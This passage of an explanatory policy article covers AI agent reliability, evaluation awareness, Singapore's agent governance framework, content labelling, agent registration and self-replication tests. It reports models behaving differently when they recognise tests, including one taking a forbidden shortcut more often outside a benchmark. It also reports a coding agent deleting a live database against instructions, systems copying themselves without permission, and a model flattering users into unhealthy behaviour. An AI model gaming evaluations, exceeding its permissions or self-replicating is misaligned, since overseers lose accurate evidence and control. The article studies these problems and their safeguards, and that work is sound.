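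Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. None of the models was very consistent, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. That should concern anyone planning to use an agent with customers, because customers all phrase their requests differently.

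Newer models were better at estimating their own chance of success and broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The study covers only two benchmarks, each with one software set-up. Its overall reliability score is an average of components the researchers chose, and they deliberately left out safety. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% would still get a high average score, even though nobody should use it.

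Their results support Tabassi's complaint about benchmarks, but they also suggest that part of the problem is easy to fix, because running each task five times and rewording the instructions requires no new science. The researchers also argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it works alone, which fits Rebecca Finlay's advice to the panel to consider the stakes and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. A programmer can use a coding assistant that is right 90% of the time because the programmer checks its work, but a company that lets the same system issue refunds overnight will learn of its mistakes when customers report them.

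### What a thousand clean tests leave open

If testers check for one serious failure, such as an agent deleting files it should have kept, and see none in 1,000 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. This follows from the rule that gave three billion hours for the aviation target, with tests in place of hours. At a rate of three in 1,000, ten million uses of the agent would lead to about 30,000 failures.

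The figure of 30,000 failures is an upper limit, and the agent may never fail at all. Lowering that limit to ten failures in ten million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. Many test sets for agents have far fewer than 1,000 tasks. τ-bench, for example, has 26 sound airline tasks, and a perfect record on them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

Even these limits hold only if the tests are independent of each other, the testers notice every failure and, above all, the tests are a random sample of what people will ask the agent to do. If 1% of real jobs were of a kind no tester thought of, and the agent failed one in ten of those, they would account for 10,000 failures in ten million uses. A developer could run any number of tests without discovering those failures.

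Besides sampling ordinary use, testers therefore attack a system on purpose to make it misbehave, which is called red-teaming. This is an efficient way to find faults. In a 2025 competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI products. But finding a fault doesn't show how often it will occur in normal use, and a team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. When a failure is rare and severe, developers can prove an agent dangerous by testing much more easily than they can prove it safe.

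### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, could distort results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it treats the situation as a simulation without consequences.

The study, which has two co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding jobs. For each record, the researchers asked 12 models up to five questions about whether it came from a test. A model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between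 0.76 and 0.89. At each of the three companies with several models in the study, the newest model scored highest.

The researchers asked the models directly, so these scores measure the ability to recognize tests. They don't show that a model thinks about tests unprompted, or acts differently when it does. The real-use records came from public collections that may not be typical. The choice of records mattered a good deal, because every model tended to judge Claude Opus 4.5's work as more like real use than the work of other AI systems.

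Models with scores at this level still make many mistakes in recognising tests, and tests are rare compared with real use. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of tests but also mistakes 20% of real jobs for tests, and that one job in 1,000 is a test. Only about one in 250 of the jobs it suspected would be a test. If it behaved better whenever it suspected a test, it would also behave better in a fifth of its real work. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but becomes less so with each new model that recognises tests more accurately.

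Neo Research, a research lab, found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell when they were being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their American rivals within a few months.

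Models' awareness of tests has already deprived developers of some evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to assess whether Anthropic's frontier model Claude Opus 4.6 was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test. Apollo could easily have published a good result with a caveat, so its refusal is a point in favour of independent testers, but the public was left without an independent assessment. Testers can't solve the problem by counting such remarks, either. Anthropic wrote that a later model, Mythos 5, had significant awareness of tests and did not always put it into words.

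Anthropic therefore also looked inside Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for interpreting the model's internal activity examined records of automated safety audits, and an AI judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical reading of the company's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model.

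Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 43% figure, but the criticism is that it hardly explains how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The figure could include cases where the model took more care and cases where it took less, so readers know that the safety results need correcting but not in which direction.

OpenAI has come closer to measuring the effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In both settings, an agent on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results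 substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

This result is convenient for OpenAI, because it implies that the company's products are safer than its tests suggest. The comparison is also valid only if the real situations were as difficult as the artificial ones, which is hard to ensure. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every model behaves better when it is being tested.

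*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that seems at first to contradict this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task in which it could take a forbidden shortcut. It did so in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a sentence was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the findings tentative because the test took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task.

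The two results may fit together, because the added sentence mentioned a test but also hinted at its purpose, and purpose was what mattered in OpenAI's study. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who likewise found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. On this evidence, recognising a test often makes little difference, though with some new models it may make a large one. A developer would have to measure the effect for each model and kind of test, because no single correction would work for all.

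One way to do this is to look at real use, as OpenAI has begun to do regularly, but then the most useful comparison is available only after release. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity so that it behaves in a test as it would with real users, but this requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't have.

### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

Three days before the panel, researchers had met elsewhere on Sentosa to discuss what AI safety research should do about such problems. Their conclusions appeared in July as the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Stuart Russell and Zhang sat on its 14-member steering committee, and Tabassi, Finlay and the panel's moderator, Denise Wong, also contributed. Google's Karan Bhatia was the only panellist who did not, though a Google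 DeepMind researcher took part.

It updates a report from the year before. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, dates the first meeting to 26 April 2025 and calls the result a "living document". The Decoder reported that more than 100 experts from 11 countries attended and that they left out political questions. In 2026 there were again more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries. They included academics and staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes.

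The writers drew on the International AI Safety Report, another international review of the field, and other lists of research priorities. They sent a draft to the steering committee and everyone at the meeting, and revised it over several rounds of comments. This process is good for finding what people from rival companies and countries can all accept, but less good for deciding what should come first. The writers admit that contributors disagreed about how to rank the priorities.

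The 2026 report divides safety research into four areas:

- Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe the possible harms are.
- Development covers ways of building systems that people can trust, from choosing the training data to checking the finished product.
- Control is about monitoring a system after release and stepping in when something goes wrong.
- Societal resilience means preparing everyone else, such as hospitals, schools and power companies, for failures and misuse that the first three don't prevent.

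Resilience was part of the control area in the 2025 edition, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary on the OECD's AI website. It became a separate area because incidents kept increasing and prevention did not seem enough. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the organiser's page for the meeting, mentions scams, cyberattacks and sexual images made with AI. Models that anyone can download add to the problem. By the report's estimate, they were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Users can remove their safeguards, so tests before release cannot control what people do with them afterward.

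The change also affects Russell's argument to the panel that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would end the industry, because the damage from a failure depends partly on who it hits. If an electricity company can restart its grid by hand, an AI failure that could have been catastrophic might cause only a short disruption. The report includes a milder form of his warning, that nuclear and space shuttle accidents created unease that slowed progress. Russell helped oversee the report, so it is not independent support for his view.

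### What the Consensus wants from testing

The report supports much of what Tabassi and Zhang said about evaluation. It describes AI auditing as an immature field and concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability. It calls for benchmarks that predict real performance better, work in many languages and remain difficult for the newest systems. It also calls for testers to record the exact version of the system, the tools it had, the instructions it received and what counted as success. These details matter because two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently if one of them has access to email.

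To deal with evaluation awareness, the paper suggests removing clues that a situation is a test, designing tests that are harder to game, and watching for suspicious behaviour during them. It doesn't claim that these measures will work indefinitely, and says it is unclear how well future systems will recognise a carefully designed test. If models keep getting better at recognising tests, a more realistic test may work only until the next model is released.

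Some of the other priorities would extend testing into real life. The report recommends field tests that begin with a few users under close supervision and grow gradually, as drug trials do. It also describes a study of posts on a Reddit forum, in which researchers saw a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence on chatbots nearly six months before the mainstream press covered it. This is the kind of evidence "in the wild" that Tabassi asked for on the panel, according to Computer Weekly. The posts were public and cheap to collect, but they revealed the dependence only after it had developed.

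The report also calls for secure facilities where outside testers could examine a model without being able to copy it, and where the developer couldn't see which tests they ran. This would avoid the weakness in the Boeing 737 MAX's certification, where the manufacturer did most of the checking itself. The methods for building such facilities are known, according to the report, but developers would still have to let the testers in.

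Better tests would have helped in some cases. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users so much that it encouraged some in unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

But the Consensus also concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A later chapter more cautiously describes "some" incidents as "likely" preventable, and the Consensus gives no count. Its clearest example is AI that produces fake nude images of real people. Developers already know how to filter training data and make a model refuse such requests. Most reputable companies do so for their closed models, but some commercial providers didn't. The Consensus attributes this to weak incentives and a lack of accountability, and predicts that avoidable incidents will continue unless these change.

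The same seems true of one of the best-known accidents with an agent. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to. A longer benchmark might have revealed that the agent sometimes ignored instructions. Denying it permission to delete live data would have protected the customer either way, and software companies had restricted human employees in this way for decades.

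## Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's guidance for companies that use agents starts with limits on what an agent may do, which were missing in the Replit accident, and then covers testing, release and monitoring. This is roughly what Tabassi asked for on the panel, but the guidance is voluntary.

Teo announced the first version of the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the first of its kind in the world. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reached version 1.5 on 20 May, the day before the panel, after more than 60 companies had given feedback. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It treats the companies that train frontier models mainly as suppliers.

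### What IMDA recommends

The framework has four parts:

- Assess and limit the risks beforehand. A company decides whether an agent suits the job at all, then restricts the tools, data and systems it can reach.
- Make people accountable. The company settles who is responsible for what, including its suppliers, and chooses the points at which a person must approve the agent's next step.
- Use technical controls. The company builds in restrictions, tests the agent's whole way of working as well as its final answers, releases it gradually and keeps watching it.
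- Help users act responsibly. Users learn what the agent can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Staff also keep practising their basic skills, so that they can take over if it fails.

Much of the practical advice favors limits that an agent can't get around. An agent told not to use a certain tool may misread or lose track of the instruction, whereas blocking access to the tool works regardless of what the agent understands. IMDA accepts that fixed rules don't suit every risk. For example, harmful content takes too many forms for a simple filter to catch, so another AI model may have to look for it.

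Version 1.5 includes more about agents that work together. One agent might offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another blocks them to protect revenue. Pricing agents at rival companies might drift towards the same high prices without anyone telling them to collude. IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as separately, limiting the memory they share and making them communicate in fixed formats. This is feasible inside one company, but when the agents belong to several companies, no single company can test them all together.

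Agents bought from suppliers pose a related problem, because the customer may not know what data they keep or how they reach decisions. IMDA advises customers to ask suppliers for disclosures and activity logs, and to give the agent fewer tasks if the answers are inadequate. By default, the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, confines each supplier's agents to that supplier's own software. A small firm can do the same, though it probably can't negotiate for better logs.

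The third main addition concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, especially one that has usually been right. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since a low rate or a very short time may mean that they approve everything. The overruling rate is hard to interpret by itself. A rate of 0.1% could come from a perfect reviewer of an agent that is wrong once in 1,000 requests, or from a reviewer who catches only one in five errors by an agent that is wrong once in 200. A company could tell the two apart by inserting requests it knows to be bad, as airports add images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners check.

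The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) also pointed its clients to new advice on matching the review of an update to the size of the change. A reworded instruction may need only a light review, while a new underlying model may need a full one. Aviation regulators take a similar approach, but here the company reviews its own updates.

The framework describes a test in which Google and three Singapore agencies tried out agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. One agent filled in applications for social assistance and was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details, but in a significant number of cases it included them. The testers had recorded its reasoning at each step and found that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had.

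### What two companies let their agents do

Dayos, a Singapore-based software company, uses an agent to handle its staff's requests for IT help. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
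|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve them without an engineer, after the user confirms the proposed solution |
| 30% | Faulty links between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Releasing live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

A reviewer also audits a sample of the first tier biweekly. Dayos considers this enough because every action in that tier is reversible.

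I doubt that all of these actions can be undone. An engineer can cancel a password reset, but if an impostor requested it, cancelling doesn't undo what the impostor has already read. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help in that case, because the impostor is the one confirming. The agent also classifies each request, so it could mistake a change of permissions for a routine access request. That mistake would do little harm if the agent's account cannot change permissions, but it could be serious if only the agent's instructions prevent it. Dayos's description doesn't specify which is the case.

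Dayos says the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rate.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sets its rules by the kind of operation. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, can write, test and release software. By default it may read files and list folders alone, but it needs a person's approval for most other things:

- Editing files requires approval, which lasts for one session.
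- Running a command on the computer requires approval, which can be permanent for a project or a particular command.
- Fetching something from the internet requires approval.
- Using an outside tool depends on rules that allow it, forbid it or make the agent ask, with an extra check the first time it connects to a new tool server.

CodeBuddy shows a plain-language explanation of complicated commands before asking the user to approve them. In Tencent's example, the explanation is that a command will copy and compress a database without changing the original. If the explanation is accurate, a programmer who can't read the command can still make a reasonable decision.

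The permanent approvals are the weak point, because they let the agent run those commands without asking again. Tencent therefore monitors commands for signs of tampering, and the agent must ask again if one looks suspicious. For example, if a programmer has approved a command that downloads documentation, CodeBuddy could still stop a version that also writes an unexpected file, but only if the monitor detects the difference. Users and their employers can also loosen the defaults for projects they consider low-risk, so the decision to require fewer approvals may be made by an engineer who is tired of giving them.

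Replit's accident would have been less likely under either company's rules. Dayos's agent doesn't touch live systems, and CodeBuddy would have had to ask before running a command that deleted a database, unless someone had already permanently approved that command.

### Finlay's three questions

Finlay's panel questions about stakes, reversibility and access come from *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which her organisation, Partnership on AI, published in September 2025. The report's term for access is "affordances", which include what the agent remembers between sessions and whether it can choose and combine tools on its own.

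The table applies the questions to an agent that drafts meeting notes and one that pays invoices.

| Question | Drafting meeting notes | Paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake? | Usually little: a wrong date or a missed decision | Money, confidential bank details and the company's relations with suppliers |
| Can anyone reverse its actions? | Yes, while the notes are still a draft | Often not, once the money has reached another account |
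| What access does it need? | One recording or transcript and a place to save the draft | Invoices from outsiders, supplier records and the payment system |

The first agent can work alone if someone who attended the meeting reads the draft. But small changes to the job can alter the answers. The stakes are high if the meeting was about dismissing an employee, and a mistake is no longer reversible if the agent emails its notes to everyone invited. The company should therefore ask the questions again whenever it gives the agent a new tool or a new kind of meeting.

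The company could sensibly let the second agent read invoices, match them to orders and prepare payments, while a person approves any payment that is large, goes to a new supplier or uses changed bank details. It would also need to limit the total, because an agent that could pay up to $1,000 at a time without approval and handled 400 invoices a day could send out $400,000 a day without anyone checking. Invoices also come from strangers, who could hide instructions to the agent in the text.

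Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, sets limits of this kind on an agent that runs its payroll. Each month the human resources director issues an authorisation that states which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Separate hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them. A wrong payment could still go through if the total stayed within the limit.

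### Ten principles from the Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew the companion report of the 2026 Singapore Consensus from developers' documents, academic research and existing rules in several countries. It sets out ten principles in three stages:

- For design and development, the principles are least privilege, traceable identity (being able to tell which agent acted and for whom) and auditability (keeping records good enough to reconstruct what it did).
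- For testing and deployment, they are validated deployment (release criteria that match the agent's autonomy), adversarial resilience (withstanding attacks) and multi-agent stability (preventing failures that arise between agents).
- For operation and monitoring, they are runtime assurance (checking that the agent still behaves as it did when it passed its tests), interruptibility, legibility (making its decisions understandable) and human oversight.

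Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its current task requires. Companies have long applied this to employees, but usually by setting permissions once for each job. An agent may move from research to editing to sending email within minutes, so its permissions should change with each task. Developers also confine agents to closed-off parts of a computer. Anthropic found that its coding agent needed two barriers, one limiting which files it could change and one limiting its network access. With only one barrier, an attacker who took over the agent could escape it through the unrestricted route. Developers can't ensure any of this alone, because the customer often decides how much access to grant. Huawei's cloud business warns customers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

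Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does, and that the agent can't interfere. The off switch therefore has to work outside the agent's own reasoning, for instance in the system that runs it. IBM has proposed a series of escalating responses, from slowing the agent down to shutting it off permanently. Some developers also want agents to group their actions so that a person can undo a whole batch at once, because an agent that takes two actions a second will take 600 in the five minutes a person might need to notice a problem. Undoing actions works for file edits but not for sent emails, which is a reason to require approval before irreversible steps.

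Human oversight is the hardest of the three to get right, because nobody can approve every step of a long job. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it was on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some tasks. Anthropic and Perplexity have warned that people who see many requests start approving them without reading them. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries. In Anthropic's data on real use, however, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had learned when to pay attention.

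*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) likewise argues that agents require more than a human in the loop, and treats oversight as a combination of monitoring in real time, steering the agent as it works and auditing afterwards. IMDA also combines approvals with automatic monitoring, so it avoids the simplest form of the mistake, which is relying on human approval alone. But the approvals will be only as reliable as the people giving them, and a company under pressure to save money may give those people too many requests.

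The ten principles overlap heavily with IMDA's framework, but the agreement is partly circular. IMDA staff helped organise and write the Consensus, and the companion report repeatedly cites the framework as evidence that governments are converging. The report also relies on developers' own accounts of their practices and describes its findings as exploratory. It leaves out agents that work exactly as their engineers intended but pursue the wrong goals, the danger Russell has warned about for years.

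### Accrediting the testers

IMDA advises companies to test their agents, and many will need outside help. Teo said in May that companies naturally ask which testers they can trust, and she pointed to the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of IMDA, runs the programme, which accredits testing firms rather than AI systems.

According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, applicants must show that they can carry out the tests they offer, have a relevant track record and sound finances, and will do business in Singapore. They pay no fee, and accreditation lasts 12 months. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the deadline for the launch.

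The programme came slightly late. IMDA presented it on 14 October as one of three initiatives, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* lists the other two as a taskforce on AI-enabled cyber threats and a starter kit for testing agents. The kit has four steps, beginning with identifying risks and designing tests. IMDA released it after reports of agents acting in unintended ways, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026). By May, six firms, including PwC and Knovel Engineering, had shown interest in accreditation, but it isn't clear whether any has received it.

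Accreditation should help customers avoid incompetent testers, but it doesn't show that an agent is safe, as the foundation acknowledges. A test covers an agreed list of risks at one moment. It doesn't cover later updates or problems that arise when the agent connects to other companies' software, and agents change often and connect to a lot of software. The company whose agent is being tested may also choose and pay the tester, so a testing firm that finds too many faults could lose business to a more lenient one. The foundation could reduce that pressure by checking a sample of each firm's reports before renewing its accreditation.

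### Guidance without penalties

A company can ignore the whole framework without breaking the law. IMDA also lets each company judge whether the risk remaining after its precautions is tolerable. In medicine and aviation, an authority makes that judgment because the company that profits from a product doesn't bear all of the harm. Dayos has good reason to be careful with its own computers, but a company whose recruiting agent unfairly rejects applicants has less reason, since the applicants bear most of the harm and may never find out.

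Madhulika Srikumar, who leads Partnership on AI's safety programme, thinks companies will eventually build ways to monitor their agents. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, she asks whether they will start now or wait until a very public failure forces them to. Voluntary guidance leaves that choice to the companies, which is what Russell wanted to avoid.

Singapore's defence is that it is still learning what to require. Teo said the country doesn't assume markets alone can solve every problem, but warned that governments without enough technical knowledge may regulate too slowly or ineffectively. The framework's short history supports her. IMDA revised it within four months, which Parliament could hardly have done with a law, and added advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread very quickly in early 2026 and had few security controls.

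Still, a law could require companies to limit an agent's access, record its actions and keep a working off switch without mentioning OpenClaw. IMDA could put the details in guidance and update it as often as it likes. American aviation rules work much like this, with a short binding requirement and long technical guidance on how to meet it. Singapore could write such a law for high-stakes uses now and keep the rest voluntary.

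The guidance may also gain force in other ways. Companies can write it into supplier contracts, and Singapore's data protection law already allows fines if an agent leaks personal information. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard for testing generative AI that builds on IMDA's earlier voluntary toolkits. Customers and regulators elsewhere could then require companies to meet it.

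There seems to be no public evidence yet that the framework has changed what companies do. IMDA gives no figures on how many companies follow it or whether their agents cause fewer incidents. Feedback from 60 companies and attention from law firms show interest, though law firms also sell advice on such frameworks. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) strongly encourages businesses to engage with the framework, and the firm's head of technology law contributed to the update.

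The case studies can't show whether the framework has any effect either. The companies in them volunteered, so they are probably more careful than most, and IMDA set out to collect good practice that already existed. For example, the framework holds up the cautious rollout of coding agents at GovTech, the government's technology agency, but that rollout began in October 2025, three months before the framework's first version came out. To measure the framework's effect, IMDA could ask a random sample of companies which precautions they have added since January and how often someone has had to stop an agent.

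## Labelling AI content, registering agents and preventing self-replication

On the panel, Ya-Qin Zhang proposed labelling AI-generated content, registering agents and taking measures against self-replication, all of which would require more than voluntary guidance. By early December 2026, China and the European Union had compulsory labelling rules and China was building an identity system for agents, but no government seems to have banned self-replication outright. Governments have therefore done least about self-replication, which matters most for a disaster of the size Russell described.

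### China's labelling rules

Companies in China have had to label AI-generated content since 1 September 2025, under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025). A service that generates text, images, sound or video has to add a label that people can see or hear, and keep it on files that users download or copy. It also has to put a hidden label in the metadata, the information stored with a file, recording that AI made the content and which provider's service produced it.

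A national standard sets the format of the labels, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. The visible label can be the letters "AI" in the text or as a superscript. In audio, it can be a spoken notice or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code.

Other parties have duties too:

- App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and check their labelling materials, according to Loeb & Loeb (2025).
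- Social media platforms must look for the hidden label in what people upload and tell viewers if they find it. If the label is missing but the user admits using AI, or the platform's own software detects signs of it, the platform adds a weaker notice that the content may be artificial.
- Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it.

The rules also forbid tampering with labels. Caixin Global (2025) reported that large companies, including DeepSeek and the video platform Douyin, had taken steps to comply. Zhipu AI's chatbot adds a disclaimer to text that users copy, though they can delete it before pasting the text elsewhere. A provider may legally omit the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider then keeps a record for at least six months.

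The rules address a familiar harm. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes fake videos in which the voice of Lei Jun, founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, complained about traffic and holidays and insulted people. The videos had more than 120 million views. A label would have told most of those viewers that the voice was fake, but someone could still have made the videos with software that adds no label.

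### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires fewer visible labels. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and publishers have had to label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This narrower duty may work better, because people could start ignoring labels if they appeared on every retouched photo.

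Companies that build AI generators must also mark their systems' output in a form that other software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The law requires these marks to be robust only as far as technically feasible. A voluntary code of practice published in June gives guidance on making them.

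### What survives editing

A screenshot does not keep a file's metadata, and many platforms remove it when they process an upload. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such metadata to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it was artificial. China's rules are stronger on this point, since AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) lists preserving labels among platforms' duties.

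A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. In one method for text, the model uses a secret rule to split the possible next words into two halves, and slightly favours one half as it writes. Ordinary text takes about half its words from the favoured half by chance. If *g* of the *T* words in a text come from that half, a detector calculates

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Only about one unmarked text in 30,000 scores above 4 by chance. If 70% of a marked text's words come from the favoured half, the detector needs about 100 words to reach that score. If rewriting lowers that share to 55%, the detector needs about 1,600 words. It can therefore still find the watermark in an edited report when an edited social media post would be too short.

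*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) found that a detector could still recognise watermarked text after people had paraphrased it thoroughly, but needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Hanlin Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that no watermark can survive an attacker who can keep making small changes and can tell whether the quality has dropped. China's rules encourage watermarks but require only the metadata.

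Labels mainly identify AI content from people who follow the rules. They may even help rule-breakers, because viewers used to seeing labels on AI-generated videos could trust an unlabelled one. Labels are still worth having because they cost little and help against ordinary deception and confusion, which are common.

### How an agent could carry an identity

If an agent orders 500 printers for a company that wanted five, the shop needs to know whose agent it was. Traceable identity, one of the Singapore Consensus's ten principles, covers such cases. Many agents currently log in as their user, so the shop can't tell the two apart. A system of identities could work like this:

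1. A company proves its legal identity to a registrar and registers its agent. The registrar issues a code for the product.
2. Each running copy of the agent gets a credential, a digital pass that expires soon and works only on approved computers.
3. When a customer gives the agent a job, the credential records who authorised it and what it may do, such as spend up to $1,000 on office equipment.
4. The shop checks the credential and refuses an order that exceeds the limit.
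5. If something still goes wrong, the shop reports the code. The registrar identifies the responsible company and can cancel the credential.

Parts of this already exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its requests to websites, so a site can check that they come from that agent. But some agents create helpers that last only seconds, far too many for a public register to list. The register would have to list companies and products, and companies would have to keep their own records of the short-lived helpers. Companies would also need to update an entry when they changed the underlying model, since the same entry could otherwise cover an agent that behaves quite differently.

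China has gone furthest towards such a system. On 8 May 2026, thirteen days before Zhang spoke, three Chinese government bodies published a policy on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The policy proposes to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms" that would hold agents' digital identities and information about their developers, but it doesn't oblige anyone to use them. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require filings, tests and recalls. Office and entertainment agents are subject mostly to self-assessment and industry rules.

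A national standard followed on 26 June. According to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026), it has seven parts, including one on identity codes, and aims to create a single identity system for all agents. It should also make agents cheaper to build, because companies can use standard components. The May policy encourages companies to follow such standards but does not require them to. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that in November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed a voluntary pact promising ways to verify agents, along with seven other measures.

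Elsewhere, the US standards agency NIST has begun work on identity for agents, and the EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems. That database would list products, so a shop couldn't use it to identify which agent had placed an order. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have required all agents to be registered. National efforts also need to be compatible, since a code issued in Shenzhen is useful to a bank in Frankfurt only if the bank can check it.

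Agents that run on freely downloadable models are the hardest to register because anyone can connect such a model to a web browser at home without telling a registrar. Governments could instead require the businesses that agents deal with, such as banks, cloud companies and large websites, to refuse agents without credentials, much as browsers warn people about sites without a valid security certificate. An unregistered agent could still pose as a human customer by clicking through the same pages. Catching it would require identity checks on everyone, which would greatly reduce people's privacy online.

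Criminals could also steal credentials. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, lists hijacked credentials and forged identities among the risks of agents. Registration would help most when a legitimate company's agent makes a mistake and someone has to stop it or pay for the damage. It would also help if many copies of a popular agent failed at once, because the registrar could suspend them all.

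### What the self-replication tests found

The self-replication that worries safety researchers is an AI system copying itself to other computers without permission. To do this, it needs its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the surrounding software, and a computer powerful enough to run the copy.

In March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reported that AI systems had already crossed this red line. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 systems the whole task of copying themselves, and 11 produced a working copy. Some of the models were small enough to run on a personal computer. Earlier evaluations had tested the necessary skills separately and found that models lacked the planning and persistence to combine them.

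Four months later, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a study led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reached a milder conclusion. It found that no model it assessed had crossed the red line for self-replication, and it placed most models in its lowest risk category and a few reasoning models in the middle one.

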